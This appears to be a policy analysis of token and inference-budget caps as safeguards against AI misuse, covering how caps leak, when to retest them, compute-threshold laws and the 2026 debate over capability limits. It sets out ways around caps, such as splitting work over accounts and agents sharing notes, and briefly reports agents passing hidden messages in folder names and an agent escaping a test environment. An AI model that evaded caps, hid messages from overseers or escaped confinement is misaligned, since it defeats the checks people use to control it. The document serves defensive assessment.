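A provider enforces a cap by counting tokens, turns or money for some unit, usually a session or an account. The cap holds only while all the work on a task stays within one unit. An assessor can measure how badly it leaks by adding up everything that went into a task and dividing by the cap:

leak factor = tokens used on one task, in all sessions and accounts / cap

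In AISI's illustration, each doubling of the budget adds about 5.4 percentage points to the success rate, so a leak factor of F adds about 5.4 × log₂(F) points. A cap of 2 million tokens should hold the success rate to 5%. A leak factor of 2 raises it to about 10%, a factor of 10 to 23%, and a factor of 25 to 30%. These figures assume that later work builds on earlier work. If every session starts from scratch, the gain depends on how success rates vary between tasks, as it does for restarts.

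A provider can estimate the leak factor in advance by asking a test team to finish a long, harmless task under the cap, using only what is available to an ordinary customer.

### Five ways around a cap

| Way around | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting a task over sessions, accounts or providers | Sessions stop near the cap, and others soon continue on the same target | Count use per customer or per target, and check identities |
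| Agents sharing notes | An agent uses a password or file location that it never found itself | Separate the agents' storage and credentials, or give them one shared budget |
| Resuming from saved memory | A new run opens with a summary of unfinished work and skips the usual exploration | Carry the tokens already used over to the new run |
| Switching to an open-weight model | A downloadable model passes the tests that justified the cap | The provider has none, so defenders must protect the targets |
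| A new model needing fewer tokens | The smallest budget at which any run succeeds has fallen | Retest, then lower the cap or stop relying on it |

Splitting a task turns a cap into a fee. If an attack needs T tokens, the cap is B tokens per account and each extra account costs a dollars, the attacker pays an additional

a × (T/B − 1)

with T/B rounded up. Suppose an extra account costs $20. For The Last Ones, which takes at least 30 million tokens, a cap of 20 million then adds $20 to the attack, and a cap of 2 million adds $280. Even the lower cap leaves the attack affordable. Identity checks help because they make each account more expensive.

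The pattern that suggests splitting also appears in honest work. A rule that blocked it every time would have stopped Carlini's compiler project, so a reviewer has to look at what the sessions were doing.

If the attacker uses several providers, none of them sees the total. Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, expects this problem to grow. His *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025) points out that training a large model favours a single huge data centre, while running one can be spread over many sites and suppliers. Rules that require suppliers to know their customers then work less well. The target can sometimes count attempts more easily, because a login page that locks after ten failures counts every failure, whichever provider's model made it.

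Agents that share notes can turn many small budgets into one large one. In the earlier example of an agent that runs out of permitted ideas after 20 million tokens, five separate runs had a 1% chance of a violation, while one run of the same total length had a 33% chance. Notes can bring the risk from the five runs much closer to that of the long run, because an agent that reads what has already failed starts where the others stopped.

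An operator can test for such a channel by giving each of two agents half of the information a task requires. If either agent solves the task, they have been in contact. If both fail, a channel may still exist, since the agents may not have looked for each other. The test should cover storage meant for other purposes, because OpenAI's agents passed messages in folder names.

Saved memory can also let a user get around a per-session cap over time. The summaries that let one long run continue also let a user resume it in a new session by pasting them in. If reading the summary takes 100,000 tokens per session, 25 sessions of 2 million tokens leave 47.5 million for new work, nearly as much as one run of 50 million. Deleting all saved files would prevent some of this but would also hurt people who return to a project the next day. Carrying the token count forward to the new session is less disruptive,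 but it fails if the user moves the summary to another account.

A provider loses all control once an attacker switches to an open-weight model. AISI notes that a developer can't withdraw a model once its weights are public, and that people with the weights can often easily undo its training to refuse harmful requests. Open models trail closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks, so a cap on a closed model mainly gives defenders time to prepare. A developer can't rely on a cap after publishing a model's weights, so it should base the decision to publish on the budgets attackers can afford.

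High running costs offer some protection against misuse of open-weight models, but they do not deter every user. Ord argues that a model that needs a lot of inference compute is less attractive to people who want to use it at scale. Someone who needs only a few results can concentrate compute on those, which makes more models capable enough for that purpose. Ord gives the example of a person seeking information needed to obtain chemical or biological weapons.

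### When to reassess

A cap also weakens when nobody evades it, because new models need fewer tokens. Suppose the cheapest known attack takes T tokens, the cap is B, and token use falls by a factor of f each year. The attack fits under the cap after

years = log(T / B) / log(f)

On capture-the-flag tasks, token use fell by a factor of about 4 in roughly a year. With f = 4 and T = 30 million, the cap would last this long:

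| Cap | Time until the attack fits |
|---|---|
| 20 million tokens | 3.5 months |
| 10 million | 9.5 months |
| 5 million | 15.5 months |
| 2 million | 23 months |

These times are rough estimates because the trend is based on short tasks, and progress comes in jumps when developers release new models. If token use fell as sharply as the cost of breaking into Zero Energy did between the two Astra models, the attack would fit under the 20-million cap after a single release.

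An assessor should therefore test the cap again before any new model runs under it, and also when:

- the harness gains memory, helper agents or tools that save tokens;
- an open-weight model matches the capped model on the dangerous task;
- monitoring finds a larger leak factor than the assessor had allowed for;
- half the time given by the formula has passed.

At each review, the assessor should multiply the cap by the leak factor and look up the success rate at that budget. If that rate is no longer acceptable, the cap is too high or too leaky, even if the rate at the nominal cap hasn't changed.

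### Test budgets and deployment budgets

A developer has good reason to set low budgets for its customers and high budgets for its evaluators. A deployment cap should stop an agent from finishing dangerous work, while a capability test has to let the agent finish if it can. Using the same budget for both makes the test much less useful.

Suppose a developer caps its agent at 2 million tokens and tests it at 2 million. It finds 5% success, which correctly describes what a customer can achieve under the cap. But if the cap holds for only a share v of attackers and the rest can use L tokens, the average success rate is

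v × S(B) + (1 − v) × S(L)

If the success rate at 50 million tokens is 30%, the average success rate is 7.5% when the cap holds for nine attackers in ten and 17.5% when it holds for half. The developer's test measured only S(B), so it can't show how much a leak would matter.

Testing at both budgets shows what the safety of the model depends on:

| Result at the cap | Result far above the cap | Meaning |
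|---|---|---|
| Agent fails | Agent fails | The model lacks the ability, at least up to the larger budget |
| Agent fails | Agent succeeds | Safety depends on the cap and on other safeguards |
| Agent succeeds | Agent succeeds | The cap gives no protection against this task |

McFadyen and colleagues also argue for testing models across a wide range of budgets. Results at large budgets indicate what well-resourced attackers could do, and results at small budgets indicate how many people could afford an attack. They also want evaluators to compare generations of models at the same budgets over a large range, because a small fixed budget can understate the abilities of newer models more than those of older ones.

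The amount of ability that tests under a fixed cap miss can therefore grow. AISI found that time horizons were seven times longer with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. If the horizon doubles every 2.9 months at the larger budget and every 4.7 months at the smaller one, as in the earlier example, the gap grows to about 21-fold after a year. These figures are uncertain, but a developer that tested only at the smaller budget would miss any growth in the gap.

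Cost is a weak reason for a large developer not to check whether a cap holds, since five runs of 50 million tokens on each of 100 tasks cost only about $5,000.

A better objection is that large tests are themselves dangerous. Those 500 runs could use 25 billion tokens. At an assumed violation rate of 0.1% per million tokens, evaluators should expect about 25 violations, rather than one if they stopped every run at 2 million tokens. Evaluators often remove other protections too. OpenAI did this to measure its models' full ability in the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

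Evaluators can resolve much of this conflict by allowing many tokens while tightly restricting network access and other outside actions. They then learn what the model can do with a large budget, and the confinement limits the damage a violation can cause. OpenAI's plans for stronger confinement and closer monitoring of its research agents fit this approach.

### Rules that count training compute

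Several laws use training compute to decide which AI models or companies need closer oversight. They measure it in floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are single steps of arithmetic. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. California's SB 53 uses 10^26 FLOP, together with revenue, to select the companies it covers. President Biden's executive order, since rescinded, also used 10^26 FLOP.

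A model's training compute stays the same whether it later runs for a minute or a month. Ord argues that a model below a threshold could therefore match one above it by using more inference compute. Research by Epoch AI, which Ord cites, found that ten times as much inference compute can improve performance as much as 3 to 10 times as much training compute. If a tenfold increase in inference compute is worth an r-fold increase in training compute, making up a G-fold training gap takes

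extra inference compute = G^(1 / log₁₀ r)

The table applies this to a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU threshold.

| Training compute to match | If r = 10 | If r = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 10 times the inference compute | 125 times |
| 10^26 FLOP | 100 times | About 16,000 times |
| 10^27 FLOP | 1,000 times | About 1.9 million times |

Ord's example, in which 10,000 times the inference compute raises such a model to the level of 10^27 FLOP, lies between the two columns. MIRI's estimate that a tenfold training gap takes about 25 times the inference compute also fits the range. The largest numbers in the table may be unattainable with any budget, since performance often levels off after the budget has grown by a few factors of ten. The smaller ones are realistic for someone who cares about only a few tasks and can put the whole budget into them.

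Ord doesn't conclude that governments should abandon training thresholds. Models with large training budgets also gain from inference compute, and in 2025 Ord expected the most capable models to remain those with the most compute. Figures published in December 2026 weaken this argument. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that most Claude models released that year used less than 10^26 FLOP in training, including some of the most capable models anywhere. A rule that applied only to individual models above 10^26 FLOP would have missed them. SB 53 may be less affected because it selects companies.

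Ord discusses two ways to update the thresholds. Regulators could add a lower threshold, such as 10^24 FLOP, for models that have had further training to make use of large inference budgets. This would cover more of the relevant models but make the rules less simple to apply. Regulators could instead test what a model can do with a large inference budget and classify it by the result. The EU's AI Office could adopt such tests under the existing Act because it already has the power to designate models by their capabilities, but California could not do so under SB 53.

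Ord notes that the EU threshold leads to oversight only when a company places a model on the EU market. Before then, a company can use a stronger model internally, as OpenAI did with the main model in the Hugging Face break-in. Its researchers may give such a model the largest budgets.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which details what the Act requires for the most advanced models, addresses the problem more directly. According to Ord, it requires developers to account for inference compute. That is better than judging a model by answers it gives without any reasoning. But a developer could claim to have done this after testing with either 1 million or 100 million tokens, and the two tests might lead to opposite conclusions.

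OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also publish frameworks for deciding when a model's abilities call for stronger safeguards. A promise in such a document to measure a model's full capability doesn't amount to a budget. An assessor who relies on a framework, or on a developer's claim to follow the Code, should look for answers to four questions:

1. How many tokens, attempts, hours or dollars did the evaluators allow for each task?
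2. How does that compare with what a plausible attacker could afford?
3. Did they test above the budget that customers get?
4. Was success still rising at the limit, and if so, did the developer allow for that in its decision?

If the document sets no figure for the first question, two evaluators could both follow it and reach different verdicts on the same model.

### The dispute over capability limits

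In late 2026, the leading developers began to discuss limiting AI capability itself. In November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers adopt common limits and cross each one only after their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone. On November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

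OpenAI's post sets out two principles, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The limits can loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and a developer must show that its safeguards are adequate before passing each threshold. The post doesn't specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules. OpenAI does point out that it has already accepted a setback by pausing training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a test environment.

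OpenAI's suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. For every token in a sample, one takes the probability p that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Then

loss = average of −log p

perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2. Lower perplexity means better prediction. Developers calculate it after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text, and before reinforcement learning.

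Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own loss figures, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It does not measure what reinforcement learning adds, developers can make it look worse without making the model weaker, and a limit on pretraining alone would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers riskier.

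Kaplan supported the first point with OpenAI's published losses and scores from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. Faisal gives the figures:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Similarly, three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. On the third drawback, 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that Anthropic trains its models in thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that faulty environments contributed to recent incidents.

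Kaplan's argument concerns training, but it also applies to the budget a model gets afterwards. Perplexity is measured without tools, retries or reasoning before an answer, so a model gets the same score whether it has 2 million or 50 million tokens to use. Part of the gap in the table probably comes from inference compute, since GPT-4o answered directly while o1 reasoned at length first. Ord notes that OpenAI's results showed o1 doing better at mathematics both with more reinforcement learning and with more compute per question. A limit that ignores budget would not have accounted for either source of improvement.

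Kaplan would track three measures besides loss: a model's capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors working within the companies would verify the figures. The first two measures also depend on budget. Capability tests limit tokens or time, so a developer could stay below an agreed score by testing with a small budget. An agreement based on such scores would have to fix the budget and the harness, or set a limit on the whole success curve.

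### The case for a leaky cap and the case against it

A limit can be worth having even if people can get around it. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) make this case for OpenAI's proposal in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, though they also list its faults. They point out that a model trained never to produce the letter Z would have infinite perplexity, because it gives some real text a probability of zero, yet it could still be extremely capable. They expect auditors to notice such obvious tricks, though subtler ones might be harder to judge. They think an imperfect standard would slow development and give the companies something to improve on.

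The best argument of this kind for budget caps is that getting around a cap makes an attacker easier to notice. Someone who needs 15 accounts to finish an attack gives the provider 15 chances to detect them. If the provider has a 5% chance of catching each account, independently of the others, it has a 54% chance of catching at least one. Without a cap, the attacker would need only one account and would have a 5% chance of being caught.

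A cap can also add to other safeguards. Suppose monitoring stops 80% of attacks and the target's defences stop 90% of the rest, so 2% succeed. A cap that independently stopped half of all attacks would lower this to 1%.

One argument against caps is that they may not work independently of monitoring, because an attacker skilled enough to split a task over many accounts may also know how to avoid monitoring. If the cap stops only people the monitors would have stopped anyway, the figure stays at 2%. OpenAI similarly concluded from the Hugging Face break-in that its security controls had to be robust and independent of one another.

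Worse, a low test score at the cap may persuade the developer to weaken its other safeguards. If the developer relaxes monitoring until it stops only half of attacks, 2.5% of attacks succeed even with a fully independent cap, which is more than with the original monitoring and no cap. Larsen and colleagues consider this kind of crowding out for perplexity limits and think the benefit of creating a first standard probably outweighs it. That argument is weaker for budget caps, because providers already have spending limits for billing reasons, and calling one a safety measure creates no new standard.

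Larsen and colleagues also warn of an overhang, meaning progress that builds up unused behind a limit and can appear all at once if the limit fails. A budget cap creates an overhang whenever newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones did. They argue that an overhang does net harm only if the later jump outweighs the time gained, and that loosening the limit gradually can avoid the jump. A provider can raise its own cap gradually, but an attacker who finds a way around the cap gets the whole increase at once.

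A developer can avoid most of the false assurance by choosing its other safeguards as if there were no cap, using the success rate at a budget that attackers can afford. The cap then adds protection while it holds, but the decision to release the model doesn't depend on it. If the release would be acceptable only with the cap, the developer should measure the leak factor and set a date for the next test before release.
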